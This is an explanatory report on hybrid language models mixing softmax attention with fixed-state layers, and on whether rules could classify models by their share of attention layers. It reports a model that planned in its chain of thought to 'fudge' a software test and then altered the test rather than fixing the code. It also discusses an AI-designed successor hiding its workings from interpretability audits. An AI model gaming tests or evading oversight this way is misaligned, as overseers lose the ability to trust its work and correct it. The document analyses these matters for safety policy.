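# Classifying hybrid language models by the proportion of softmax attention layers

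## How attention layers and fixed-state layers process text

A hybrid language model uses two kinds of layers to carry information from earlier text to later text. Softmax attention layers keep a record of every earlier token and compare each new token with all of them. Fixed-state layers compress the earlier text into a summary whose size never changes. A rule that treats attention-based models differently from other models therefore has to specify how much softmax attention a hybrid needs to count as attention-based. The possible ways to measure that amount depend on what each kind of layer computes and stores.

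A token is a word or a piece of a word. A language model takes a sequence of tokens, the context, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write text, the software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the context and runs the model again. Inside the model, each token is represented by a vector, a list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design on which most language models still build. A transformer alternates softmax attention, which moves information between token positions, with a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately and in the same way. Any layer that moves information between positions is called a mixing layer. Because feed-forward layers don't do this, information from other tokens can reach a position only through a mixing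 layer.

### Softmax attention

A softmax attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys serve for comparison, and values carry the content that the layer passes on. Write qᵢ, kᵢ and vᵢ for the vectors of token i, and d for the number of entries in a query or key. The layer's output for token i is

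oᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

and every sum runs from token 1 to token i. The dot product qᵢ·kⱼ is a score, large when the query and the key point in the same direction. The exponential makes all scores positive and magnifies the differences between them, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. These two steps together are the softmax. The output is then a weighted average of the values. The factor √d keeps the scores from growing with the length of the vectors, which, as Vaswani and colleagues suspected, would make training harder. The sums stop at token i because a model that predicts the next token must not draw on tokens that come later.

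In a three-token example small enough to work by hand, d = 2 and the third token has the query q₃ = (1, 0).

| Token j | Key kⱼ | Value vⱼ | Score q₃·kⱼ | Score / √2 | Exponential | Weight w₃ⱼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.414 | 4.113 | 0.576 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.140 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.707 | 2.028 | 0.284 |

The exponentials add up to 7.141, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The output is 0.576 × (1, 0) + 0.140 × (0, 1) + 0.284 × (1, 1) = (0.860, 0.424). Token 1, whose key best matches the query, gets more than half the weight. A real layer runs several such calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own smaller queries, keys and values. The base model of Vaswani and colleagues had eight heads per layer, with 64 entries in each query and key.

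### Quadratic cost and the KV cache

In the example, the first token needs one comparison (with itself), the second two and the third three, for a total of six. For n tokens the total is n(n + 1)/2. A context of 1,000 tokens takes 500,500 comparisons per head and one of 2,000 tokens takes 2,001,000, so doubling the context roughly quadruples the work. Vaswani and colleagues give the computation in an attention layer as proportional to n²d, where d is the full width of the token vectors. For a recurrent layer, which updates a running state token by token, they give nd². By that count, attention takes less computation when n is smaller than d, which was true of most sentences that translation systems handled in 2017 but is not true of a context of a million tokens.

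Generating text takes additional memory. Since no token draws on later ones, the keys and values of the earlier tokens stay the same when a new token arrives. The software therefore stores them in the KV cache and computes only the new token's query, key and value. Old queries are not needed again. A fourth token in the example would use k₁, k₂, k₃ and the three values from the cache. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) state in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* that the work for each new token then grows in proportion to the length of the context. Some older papers describe the work per generated token as growing with the square of the length, which assumes that the model recomputes everything at each step.

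Loading stored keys and values often slows an attention layer more than the arithmetic does. The chip has to fetch all of them from memory at every step before it can use them, and *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a severe bottleneck.

Two widely used designs shrink the cache and keep the softmax. Ainslie and colleagues proposed grouped-query attention (GQA), in which each group of query heads shares one set of keys and values. A layer with 64 query heads in 8 groups stores an eighth of what it would store if every head had its own keys and values. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes multi-head latent attention (MLA), which compresses a token's keys and values for all heads into one short vector. The cache holds only that vector and a small key that encodes the token's position. In the MLA layers of the Kimi Linear model, the vector and key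 together contain 576 numbers per token, according to *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026). Both designs still add an entry to the cache for every token.

### Linear attention

The exponential is what obliges a softmax layer to keep every key. The quantity exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) depends on query and key jointly, so the layer cannot work it out before the query arrives, and it has to do so afresh for each key. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced the exponential with a product in which query and key stay separate. A function φ, the feature map, turns each query and each key into another vector, and the similarity of the two becomes φ(qᵢ)·φ(kⱼ). The output is now

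oᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼ (φ(kⱼ)·φ(qᵢ)) / Σⱼ φ(kⱼ)·φ(qᵢ)

The factor φ(qᵢ) is the same in every term of both sums, so one can take it outside them:

oᵢ = Sᵢ φ(qᵢ) / (zᵢ·φ(qᵢ)), where Sᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼ φ(kⱼ)ᵀ and zᵢ = Σⱼ φ(kⱼ)

The expression vⱼ φ(kⱼ)ᵀ is a matrix that holds every entry of the value multiplied by every entry of the transformed key. All these matrices have the same dimensions, and so does their sum Sᵢ, however many tokens go into it. A new token adds one term:

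Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ + vᵢ φ(kᵢ)ᵀ and zᵢ = zᵢ₋₁ + φ(kᵢ)

After that addition, the layer can discard the token's key and value. It represents all processed tokens with one matrix and one vector, so each new token takes the same amount of computation.

The reordering gives the same result for the three tokens above. Katharopoulos and colleagues used a feature map that adds 1 to entries of zero or more, so the query becomes (2, 1) and the keys become (3, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1). Comparing the query with each key gives similarities of 7, 4 and 5, which add up to 16, and the weighted average of the values is (12/16, 9/16), or (0.75, 0.56). With running sums, S has the rows (5, 2) and (3, 3) after three tokens, and z is (6, 4). Multiplying S by the query gives (12, 9), multiplying z by the query gives 16, and dividing the first by the second again gives (0.75, 0.56).

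The result differs from the softmax output because the similarity function is different. Token 1 now has a weight of 0.44, instead of 0.58 under softmax, so in this example the layer separates the best match from the other tokens less sharply. No choice of φ removes the difference entirely because, as Katharopoulos and colleagues point out, reproducing the exponential exactly would require a feature map with infinitely many entries. Closer approximations need longer vectors and therefore a larger state. For instance, a feature map that reproduces a squared dot product saves computation only once the context exceeds the square of the key's length, or about 4,100 tokens for keys of 64 entries.

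Katharopoulos and colleagues found their simple feature map competitive with softmax attention on image generation and speech recognition. In language modelling, however, *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) reports that plain linear attention trails transformers by a large margin. The fixed-state layers in current models all update their state differently from plain linear attention.

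### Decay gates and the delta rule

Mamba-2 came to a similar update from another direction. A state-space layer, a form with roots in the mathematics of dynamical systems, keeps a hidden state h and computes

hₜ = Aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ and yₜ = Cₜᵀ hₜ

where xₜ is the input at step t and yₜ the output. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, restricted the matrix Aₜ to a single number between 0 and 1, computed afresh from the input at each step. They showed that the layer then amounts to linear attention in which older contributions fade: B corresponds to the key, x to the value and C to the query. The table writes the main fixed-state layers in one notation. It leaves out the feature map and the divisor z, as Yang and colleagues do, and I stands for the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged.

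| Layer | Update of the state | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ | Adds and never removes |
| Lightning Attention | Sₜ = γSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ | The state fades at a constant rate γ |
| Mamba-2 | Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ | The rate αₜ depends on the input |
| Gated DeltaNet | Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ | The layer also erases the old value under the current key |
| Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) | As Gated DeltaNet, with a separate αₜ for each entry of the key | Parts of the state fade at different rates |

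Suppose a text links a key of length 1 first to the value 4 and later to the value 7. Linear attention adds the two and returns 11 for that key. Mamba-2 with a decay of 0.5 returns 0.5 × 4 + 7 = 9, and also halves everything else in the state. The delta rule subtracts what the state holds for the key before it writes the new value. At full strength (β = 1), it returns 7 and doesn't change what the state holds for keys at right angles to this one. But it corrects only one association per token, so it cannot clear the state quickly when a text changes subject. Gated DeltaNet therefore adds a decay factor, α. A value near 0 wipes the state, and with a value near 1 the layer behaves almost like the plain delta rule. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced KDA, which refines the decay so that the layer makes better use of its limited memory.

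Yang and colleagues compared the mechanisms in models of 1.3 billion parameters that had to find an item in a long text. When the item was a pass-key in 8,000 tokens, a model with the delta rule alone scored 98.8 per cent, Gated DeltaNet 91.8 and Mamba-2 30.4. On a harder task, finding a number in 4,000 tokens, the delta rule alone scored 18.6 per cent, Mamba-2 56.2 and Gated DeltaNet 92.2. Gated DeltaNet dropped to 29.6 per cent on the harder task at 8,000 tokens, so better updates delay the state's failure but do not prevent it.

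All these layers can train on many tokens at once, even though they are defined step by step. The software splits a text into chunks, processes the tokens within each chunk using large matrix multiplications, much as attention does, and passes only the state from one chunk to the next.

### What a fixed state cannot hold

A matrix can return the exact value for each of several keys only if the keys are at right angles to one another, and a space of 128 dimensions has at most 128 such directions. With more associations than that, some keys overlap, and a query for one also returns part of another's value. Yang and colleagues call this a memory collision. A head with keys and values of 128 entries has a state of 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers. Under softmax attention, the same head would cache 256 numbers per token, so its cache would outgrow the fixed state after 64 tokens.

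A fixed-size state limits how much text a model can copy, whatever its update rule. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Repeat After Me* by counting states. A state of b bits can take 2ᵇ different values. If there are more possible strings than states, two different strings must leave the model in the same state, and the model then produces the same output for both. For random strings of L tokens from a vocabulary of size D, any model whose state has fewer than L log₂D − 1 bits fails to copy the string more than half the time.

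Arora and colleagues prove a related result for recall, the ability to retrieve a specific item from earlier in the context. In their test task, the model reads pairs such as A 4, B 3, C 6 and must then give the number paired with each letter. To solve it, any model that reads the sequence from left to right into a state needs a state whose size in bits grows at least in proportion to the sequence length. Softmax attention meets this bound because its state is the KV cache, which grows with the sequence.

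These proofs have little bearing on texts of moderate length. Jelassi and colleagues note that a state of 1,000 numbers at 32 bits each has room for at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and current models have far larger states. Ordinary prose also takes fewer bits to store than random strings because it is more predictable. But a model with enough room in its state may not learn to use it. When Jelassi and colleagues trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 characters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state model.

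### Hybrid models

A hybrid model contains both softmax attention and fixed-state layers, usually in a repeating pattern. In Qwen3-Next, for example, one softmax attention layer follows every three Gated DeltaNet layers, as Sebastian Raschka describes in an overview of such models. In some hybrids, the softmax layers use sliding-window attention, which compares each token only with a fixed number of recent ones. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) notes that this variant's memory use stays constant as the context grows. However, no layer in such a model can look up a distant token directly.

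Designers keep full attention, which is softmax attention over the entire preceding context, because it can look up any earlier token. Once a fixed-state layer has overwritten a detail, it cannot recover that detail from its state. A full-attention layer caches a separate entry for every token and can return to any of them, even if the token becomes relevant only later. *FG²-GDN* (2026) describes this division of labour in its own hybrid, where the MLA layers handle tasks that benefit from comparing all pairs of tokens and the linear layers carry information over long distances efficiently. As Raschka observes, the fixed-state layers in a hybrid still compress the context, and adding attention layers does not change that.

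Even a few attention layers make a hybrid's total computation grow quadratically with text length, because each one compares all pairs of tokens. The hybrid saves computation by having fewer of these layers. Zhang and colleagues report that Kimi Linear, with roughly three KDA layers to each MLA layer, needs up to 75 per cent less KV cache than a model with MLA throughout and generates text up to six times as fast at a context of one million tokens. They also report that it scored higher than the all-MLA model after identical training, though this is the developers' own comparison. Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained 72 models for *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) and found that adding attention layers improved recall markedly but hardly changed general language modelling.

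## Why a rule might sort models by how much attention they use

A hybrid can match a transformer in general language modelling and still process text differently. That possibility supports an argument for a rule that sorts models by their amount of softmax attention:

1. Researchers and companies have gathered most safety tests, interpretability tools and practical experience on transformers that use softmax attention throughout.
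2. Such evidence is a weaker guide to models that work differently.
3. The amount of softmax attention in a model measures how far it differs from those transformers.
4. A successor model, above all one that an AI system designed, should therefore keep at least a certain amount of softmax attention or go through a fresh safety review.

The rule is hypothetical: real proposals to restrict architectures work by other means.

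### Evidence gathered on transformers

The first premise fits interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that researchers developed and tested its methods predominantly on transformer language models. Practical experience is less concentrated on transformers than it was. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) notes that Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-H are all hybrids. The case for treating such models as unfamiliar weakens the longer people use them.

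A change of architecture is a bigger problem for interpretability tools than for tests of behaviour, because many safety tests look only at a model's answers and can be run on any architecture. The results of those tests don't automatically carry over to a new model, but this is also true between transformers. Interpretability tools have limits even on transformers. Barez and colleagues write that current methods leave many behaviours unexplained and are hard to apply to the largest models. They add that researchers have largely not tested the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer.

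### How well interpretability methods carry over

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024), an early study, found that most of the techniques it tried worked on Mamba and on RWKV, another design with a fixed-size state. The techniques were of three kinds: steering outputs by adding a vector to the model's activations, reading provisional predictions from intermediate layers, and trying to recover knowledge from models that had learned to give false answers. All three operate on the vectors that pass between layers, which all these architectures have.

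Tools that read attention weights can't be applied directly to Mamba, because it computes no explicit weight for each earlier token. *LaTIM* (2025) therefore rewrites Mamba's computation so that an analyst can work out how much each token contributes to a later one.

Work on sparse autoencoders shows a similar divide. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few recurring components, which researchers then try to interpret. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides autoencoders for every layer of seven Qwen models, four of them Qwen3.5 hybrids. But these components are vectors, whereas a Gated DeltaNet layer updates its state by adding matrices. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) introduces an autoencoder whose components have the same form as those matrices. To test it, Young replaced what the model would have written to its state at a given token with a learned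 component. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, this disturbed the model's next-token probabilities less than simply deleting the write at 92.4 per cent of 4,851 positions. The figure for a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 model was 88.1 per cent. In the larger Qwen3.5-4B, however, the method did no better than chance. So there are tools for the part of a hybrid that has no counterpart in a transformer, but so far they work only on small models.

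A finding about one model's behaviour can hold in another architecture even when the mechanism is in a different part of the model. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) looked for the internal signal that makes a model refuse harmful requests in transformers, Mamba models, an RWKV model and Zamba2, a hybrid of Mamba-2 layers and attention. A detector of harmful requests trained on a transformer also worked on the other designs once they had rotated one model's coordinates to match another's. To control refusals, though, they had to measure the signal separately in each architecture, at the point where a layer produces new output. In Zamba2 the signal acted mainly through the Mamba layers and only weakly through the attention layers, so an auditor who examined only the attention layers would have missed most of it.

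Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, found a similar problem when they traced how hybrids look up a fact. Each prompt contained eight pairs such as "mango=wood", and the model had to give the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, which has 24 Gated DeltaNet layers and 8 softmax layers, the answer first became available at one softmax layer. This agrees with earlier research, which attributes recall in hybrids to softmax attention. But the three Gated DeltaNet layers just before that softmax layer determined which pair it looked up. When Zeng and colleagues copied the output of those three layers from a prompt about one key into a prompt about another, the model answered the first prompt's question in 99 of 100 trials. Copying only the state of the three layers had the same effect.

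Interventions of this kind are standard in transformer research and worked on the hybrid without difficulty, but the result was new. Zeng and colleagues report that the fixed-state layers that choose what to look up have no direct counterpart in the existing account of recall, which concerns attention heads. An auditor who removed the three layers and checked only accuracy would have been misled. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent because later softmax layers recovered the answer, even though the first softmax layer had almost stopped attending to the right pair.

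Overall, the 2026 studies support only a weaker form of the second premise. Most methods still work on hybrids, but researchers have to work out the places to measure, the settings and some of the explanations again. This is a much stronger reason to repeat the safety analysis for a new design than to forbid the design.

### Whether the amount of attention measures the difference

Su and colleagues offer the best support for the third premise. They studied massive activations, which are a few entries in a model's internal vectors that occur at specific tokens and are thousands of times larger than the rest. In ordinary transformers, these values stay large through most of the intermediate layers. In hybrids, they spike just before each full-attention layer and fall afterwards. Deleting the four largest entries at the input of each full-attention layer cut average accuracy by 21.9 to 63.6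 per cent, depending on the model.

The values fell less between spikes in hybrids with more full-attention layers. Su and colleagues measured what remained in the layers between two spikes as a percentage of the weaker spike's height, so 100 per cent means no decline. The table gives their results for two kinds of fixed-state layer, DeltaNet (the delta rule without a decay gate) and Gated DeltaNet, at two model sizes.

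| Fixed-state layer and model size | 1 layer in 12 has full attention | 1 in 6 | 1 in 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet, 340 million parameters | 46.5% | 82.8% | 99.8% |
| DeltaNet, 1.3 billion | 23.1% | 44.6% | 84.4% |
| Gated DeltaNet, 340 million | 39.7% | 45.2% | 86.7% |
| Gated DeltaNet, 1.3 billion | 18.4% | 26.6% | 77.8% |

Every row rises from left to right, and the same held for the three other kinds of fixed-state layer in the study. By this measure, models with more attention resemble transformers more closely, but the resemblance doesn't begin at any single share. With one full-attention layer in six, the small DeltaNet model retained 82.8 per cent and the small Gated DeltaNet model only 45.2 per cent. Size had just as large an effect, since the bigger DeltaNet model retained 44.6 per cent with the same share. A cutoff at one layer in six would put all four models in the same class.

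Studies of recall fit the premise less well. *Who Asks, Who Answers* also covers the Granite 4.0 hybrids, in which only 4 of 40 mixing layers use softmax attention and the rest are Mamba-2. Granite has a smaller share of softmax attention than Qwen3.5 and a different fixed-state layer, but it looks up facts in much the same way. Zeng and colleagues replaced the layers that select the target in the larger Granite model with those from Qwen3.5-9B, adding only a linear conversion between the two models' vectors. Accuracy returned to 94 per cent, compared with zero without a replacement. The reverse exchange worked less well, with accuracy reaching 46 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the intact model.

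Models with the same share of softmax layers can also differ. All six Qwen3.5 models in the study have one softmax layer for every three Gated DeltaNet layers. In the models with up to 9 billion parameters, a single group of fixed-state layers set the target for all the softmax layers that performed the lookup. In the two largest models, several groups shared this task. Removing these groups did no harm in the 27-billion-parameter model but reduced accuracy to 34 per cent in the 35-billion-parameter model.

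*Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) compares models by an index of how they divide recall between several mechanisms. The scores do not follow the amount of attention. Llama-3.1 8B, a transformer with softmax attention throughout, scored 0.59; RecurrentGemma, in which one layer in three uses attention, also scored 0.59; Qwen3.5-4B, with one in four, scored 0.72; and Granite, with one in ten, scored 0.60. However, one of the mechanisms was rarer in RecurrentGemma and Granite than in any other model tested, and the study leaves open whether these two use a mechanism outside its classification. The three hybrids also differ in size, in their fixed-state layers and in the reach of their attention, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the share of attention layers.

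Some changes outside the mixing layers also complicate interpretability. Many current models use a mixture of experts, which splits the feed-forward network into many smaller networks and activates only a few of them for each token. Barez and colleagues explain that altering an activation in such a model can change which experts later layers select. Researchers then struggle to separate the effect of their change from that of the new selection. A transformer with a mixture of experts still has softmax attention in every mixing layer, so a cutoff based on the proportion of attention layers would classify it as fully familiar.

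### Successors that AI systems design

The fourth premise singles out models that AI systems design, partly because an automated search could produce more candidate architectures than reviewers can study, whereas human teams release a limited number. Reviewers could at least sort the candidates quickly using a number that anyone can compute from a model's specification. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible feedback loop in which AI systems conduct AI research and produce far more capable successors within months or a few years. Slow case-by-case review would be hardest to sustain under those conditions.

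The designer might also work against the reviewers. Barez and colleagues warn that sufficiently capable models may learn to store information in ways that resist known interpretability methods. A system that designs its successor could do the same through its choice of architecture. An attention cutoff would block only designs that do this by removing attention. A system could still keep the required attention layers and move important work into the other layers, much as the fixed-state layers in Qwen3.5 already determine what the model looks up.

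Both reasons support close review of AI-designed models, whatever their architecture. They support an attention cutoff only as a trigger for that review, and only to the extent that using little attention indicates an unfamiliar design.

### Three purposes a cutoff could serve

The cutoff discussed so far is meant to keep new models similar enough to tested ones for existing evidence to apply. A regulator might also want to limit reasoning that nobody can read, or to slow gains in efficiency, and each of these three purposes needs a different rule.

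Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, describes a model that wrote in its chain of thought that it would "fudge" a software test, then altered the test instead of fixing the code. A monitor that reads the chain of thought can catch such plans. The concern about hidden reasoning is that competition may push developers towards models that don't reason in human language, if these perform as well at lower cost.

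An attention cutoff is poorly suited to preventing hidden reasoning. A hybrid can write out its reasoning in words just as a transformer can. If a transformer passed vectors instead of words from one reasoning step to the next, its reasoning would be unreadable even though it kept all its attention layers. Opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation a model can run without passing through readable text, addresses the problem more directly.

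A rule might also aim to limit efficiency gains, which are the main reason to build hybrids. Requiring a large amount of full attention would prevent some of those gains. But grouped-query attention and multi-head latent attention also improve efficiency, and they keep every softmax layer. Both would count as familiar under a rule meant to preserve existing evidence, but as progress to be restricted under a rule meant to limit efficiency.

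### Proposals that restrict architectures

One draft treaty, intended to prevent the creation of artificial superintelligence, would restrict research on AI architectures based on its effects. Article II lists "AI architectures" among the methods used to create frontier models, along with optimizers, data curation and training algorithms, but does not define the term. Article VIII restricts research that improves these methods if the improvement would make models more capable or AI development, deployment or use more efficient. An international body would classify each restricted activity as banned or as permitted under monitoring, and interpret the boundaries.

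Under this wording, the amount of attention a model uses is irrelevant. Article VIII would cover research on a faster hybrid as well as research on a faster transformer with softmax attention in every layer. A new architecture that was no more capable or efficient would not count as an improvement, however unfamiliar its internal workings. The draft would therefore help limit efficiency gains but do little to keep models familiar.

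Scher and colleagues propose a similar agreement and set its training limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also restrict research, because better algorithms and data make models more capable at the same amount of training computation. An efficient new architecture could weaken a limit on computation in this way, whether or not it used less attention.

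Delaney and colleagues want to preserve architectures whose reasoning people can monitor. The options they consider range from voluntary agreements between companies to national policies and international agreements. The choice depends on how the benefit to society compares with what they call the monitorability tax, the overall cost to a developer of keeping reasoning readable. Whatever the size of the tax, they recommend that developers test how well their models' reasoning can be monitored and publish the results, and that governments develop ways to verify compliance. They also want outside researchers to develop ways of monitoring next-generation architectures in case efforts to preserve current ones fail. None of these recommendations depends on a minimum amount of attention.

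A numerical cutoff would still offer lawmakers specificity, which *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues will help determine whether AI rules survive in United States courts. "At least a quarter of all mixing layers" is more specific than "AI architectures". Mark and Scher also expect courts to be more willing to accept a system in which developers need approval to release a model than one in which the government classifies research. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, likely covers a model's algorithms but not its weights, the numbers it learns in training. To stop researchers from publishing a low-attention design, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. An attention cutoff would therefore be easier to defend in court as a condition for releasing a model than as a ban on publishing its design.

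## The share of layers that use attention

The attention layer share is the number of softmax attention layers in a model divided by a stated total of layers. Anyone with the model's configuration file, the short text file that tells software how to build the model, can calculate it without running the model. The hard part is choosing the total. For a model with a softmax attention layers, f fixed-state layers and p feed-forward layers, developers' reports suggest two options:

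share of mixing layers = a / (a + f)

share of all layers = a / (a + f + p)

A feed-forward layer may be a single network or a mixture of experts. The counts below include every kind of softmax attention. A different rule might exclude sparse attention, or count a reused block, such as the one in Zamba, only once.

### What counts as a layer

*Jamba* (Lieber, Lenz et al., 2024) describes its model as the first production-grade hybrid of attention and state-space layers. The first release has four blocks, each with one attention layer and seven Mamba layers, so attention makes up 4 of 32 layers, or 12.5 per cent. In this count, a layer is an attention or Mamba module together with the feed-forward network that follows it. If the feed-forward networks are counted separately, attention makes up 4 of 64 layers, or 6.3 per cent.

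NVIDIA counts feed-forward networks as separate layers. Its report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives the model 52 layers, which the model's web page lists as 23 mixture-of-experts layers, 23 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers. Attention therefore makes up 11.5 per cent of all 52 layers, but 20.7 per cent of the 29 mixing layers (Mamba-2 and attention). The model would fall below a 15 per cent cutoff on the first count and above it on the second. The web page also describes the model as having "23 Mamba-2 and MoE layers, along with 6 Attention layers", which a reader could take to mean 29 layers in all.

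Calculating the share from each developer's own layer total would rank Jamba and Nemotron 3 Nano in the wrong order. Jamba would have a share of 12.5 per cent and Nemotron 3 Nano 11.5 per cent, although attention makes up one in eight mixing layers in Jamba and about one in five in Nemotron 3 Nano. A cutoff of 12 per cent would therefore class only Jamba as attention-based.

The same problem affects earlier NVIDIA models. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), the 12-billion-parameter base model has 62 layers, of which 6 are attention, 28 are Mamba-2 and 28 are feed-forward. Attention makes up 9.7 per cent of all layers and 17.6 per cent of mixing layers, so the model is below a 15 per cent cutoff by the first measure and above it by the second.

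*Nemotron-H* (2025) describes a family of models in which NVIDIA made roughly 8 per cent of all layers attention layers. The smaller model has 4 attention layers out of 52 and the larger has 10 out of 118, with the remaining layers split evenly between Mamba-2 and feed-forward. As a share of mixing layers (attention and Mamba-2), attention makes up 4 of 28 (14.3 per cent) in the smaller model and 10 of 64 (15.6 per cent) in the larger. A cutoff of 15 per cent of mixing layers would therefore put the two models in different classes, although NVIDIA built both to the same guideline.

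For comparison, NVIDIA also trained an ordinary transformer on the same data as the smaller Nemotron-H. It counted each attention layer and its feed-forward network as one layer, which gave the transformer 32 layers. For the hybrids, NVIDIA counted the two separately. That method would give the transformer 64 layers, 50 per cent of them attention. A standard transformer cannot have a higher share under this method because half its layers are feed-forward, so a rule requiring attention in more than half of all layers would exclude ordinary transformers.

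Some configuration files list attention and expert layers as separate entries. According to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, the file for an 8.4-billion-parameter model from Zyphra has 80 alternating entries, 40 for attention and 40 for experts. Dividing the attention entries by all entries would give 50 per cent, even though every mixing layer in the model uses attention.

For a rule about familiarity, it is better to measure attention layers as a share of mixing layers than of all layers, because fixed-state layers replace attention and feed-forward layers do not. The share of mixing layers also stays the same however many feed-forward networks a model has and whether or not its developer lists them separately. Qwen3.5's largest model has 15 attention layers and 45 Gated DeltaNet layers, with a feed-forward network after each, so attention makes up 12.5 per cent of all its layers.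 Adding six feed-forward layers would lower that figure to below 12 per cent without replacing any attention.

A rule would still have to define where one mixing layer ends and the next begins. Lockwood's *nemotron 3* gives the layer sequence of Nemotron 3 Super, which has 88 layers: 40 Mamba-2, 40 expert and 8 attention. Mamba-2 and expert layers alternate through most of the stack. Each attention layer comes directly after a Mamba-2 layer, and one expert layer follows the two. Attention makes up 8 of the 48 mixing layers, or 16.7 per cent. If a layer instead meant everything up to and including the next expert network, which is the closest equivalent of Jamba's pairs, the model would have 40 layers, and the 8 containing attention would make up 20 per cent.

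Every layer of Falcon-H1 runs a Mamba-2 part and an attention part on the same input and adds their outputs, as Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) explain in *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models*. The model with 0.5 billion parameters has 36 such layers. Its attention share is 100 per cent when counted by layer, because every layer contains attention, and 50 per cent when the parts are counted separately.

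Borobia and colleagues also compared small hybrids with and without their attention. Without attention, Falcon-H1-0.5B ranked the same next token first as the complete model in 65.8 per cent of cases. Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 6 attention layers out of 24, did so in 20.3 per cent. Falcon-H1 has the larger share of attention layers on either count, but its next-token choices depended less on attention. The share therefore does not measure how much a model relies on its attention layers, at least when models combine the two mechanisms in different ways.

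### Shares of production hybrids

The table gives both shares for eleven hybrids. The counts for Jamba, Nemotron-H and Nemotron 3 Nano come from the developers. The other counts come from Raschka's gallery, which he compiles and invites readers to correct. His figures for Nemotron 3 Ultra add up to the 108 layers that NVIDIA gives in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). An official classification should rely on configuration files instead of the gallery, because miscounting by one layer can change the result. For the Kimi, Qwen, GLM and Ling models, the share of all layers assumes one feed-forward network per mixing layer, as in a standard transformer.

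| Model | Attention layers | Fixed-state layers | Share of mixing layers | Share of all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 24 | 69 KDA | 25.8% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters (February 2026) | 15 | 45 Gated DeltaNet | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GLM, 320 billion (August 2026) | 11 | 34 KDA | 24.4% | 12.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (December 2025) | 6 | 23 Mamba-2 | 20.7% | 11.5% |
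| Nemotron 3 Ultra (June 2026) | 12 | 48 Mamba-2 | 20.0% | 11.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super (March 2026) | 8 | 40 Mamba-2 | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| Ling 3.0, 124 billion (August 2026) | 7 | 35 KDA | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| Nemotron-H, 8 billion (April 2025) | 4 | 24 Mamba-2 | 14.3% | 7.7% |
| Ling 2.5 (February 2026) | 10 | 70 Lightning Attention | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| Ling 3.0, 560 billion (October 2026) | 9 | 63 KDA | 12.5% | 6.3% |
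| Jamba (2024) | 4 | 28 Mamba | 12.5% | 6.3% |

Raschka describes Kimi K3, Qwen3.5 and the GLM model all as 3:1 hybrids, but the shares of their layers that use softmax attention are 25.8, 25.0 and 24.4 per cent respectively. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 would meet a threshold of at least 25 per cent, but the GLM model would not. Only Kimi K3 would meet a threshold of more than 25 per cent.

The differences in share come from single leftover layers. Qwen3.5's 60 mixing layers form exactly 15 groups of three fixed-state layers and one attention layer. Kimi K3's 93 layers form 23 such groups with one attention layer left over, and GLM's 45 form 11 groups with one fixed-state layer left over. A stack of 45 layers cannot have a share of exactly 25 per cent, because 11 attention layers make 24.4 per cent and 12 make 26.7. It is hard to see why one leftover layer should determine whether safety evidence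 from earlier models still applies, especially since the work on massive activations found no single share at which hybrids begin to resemble transformers.

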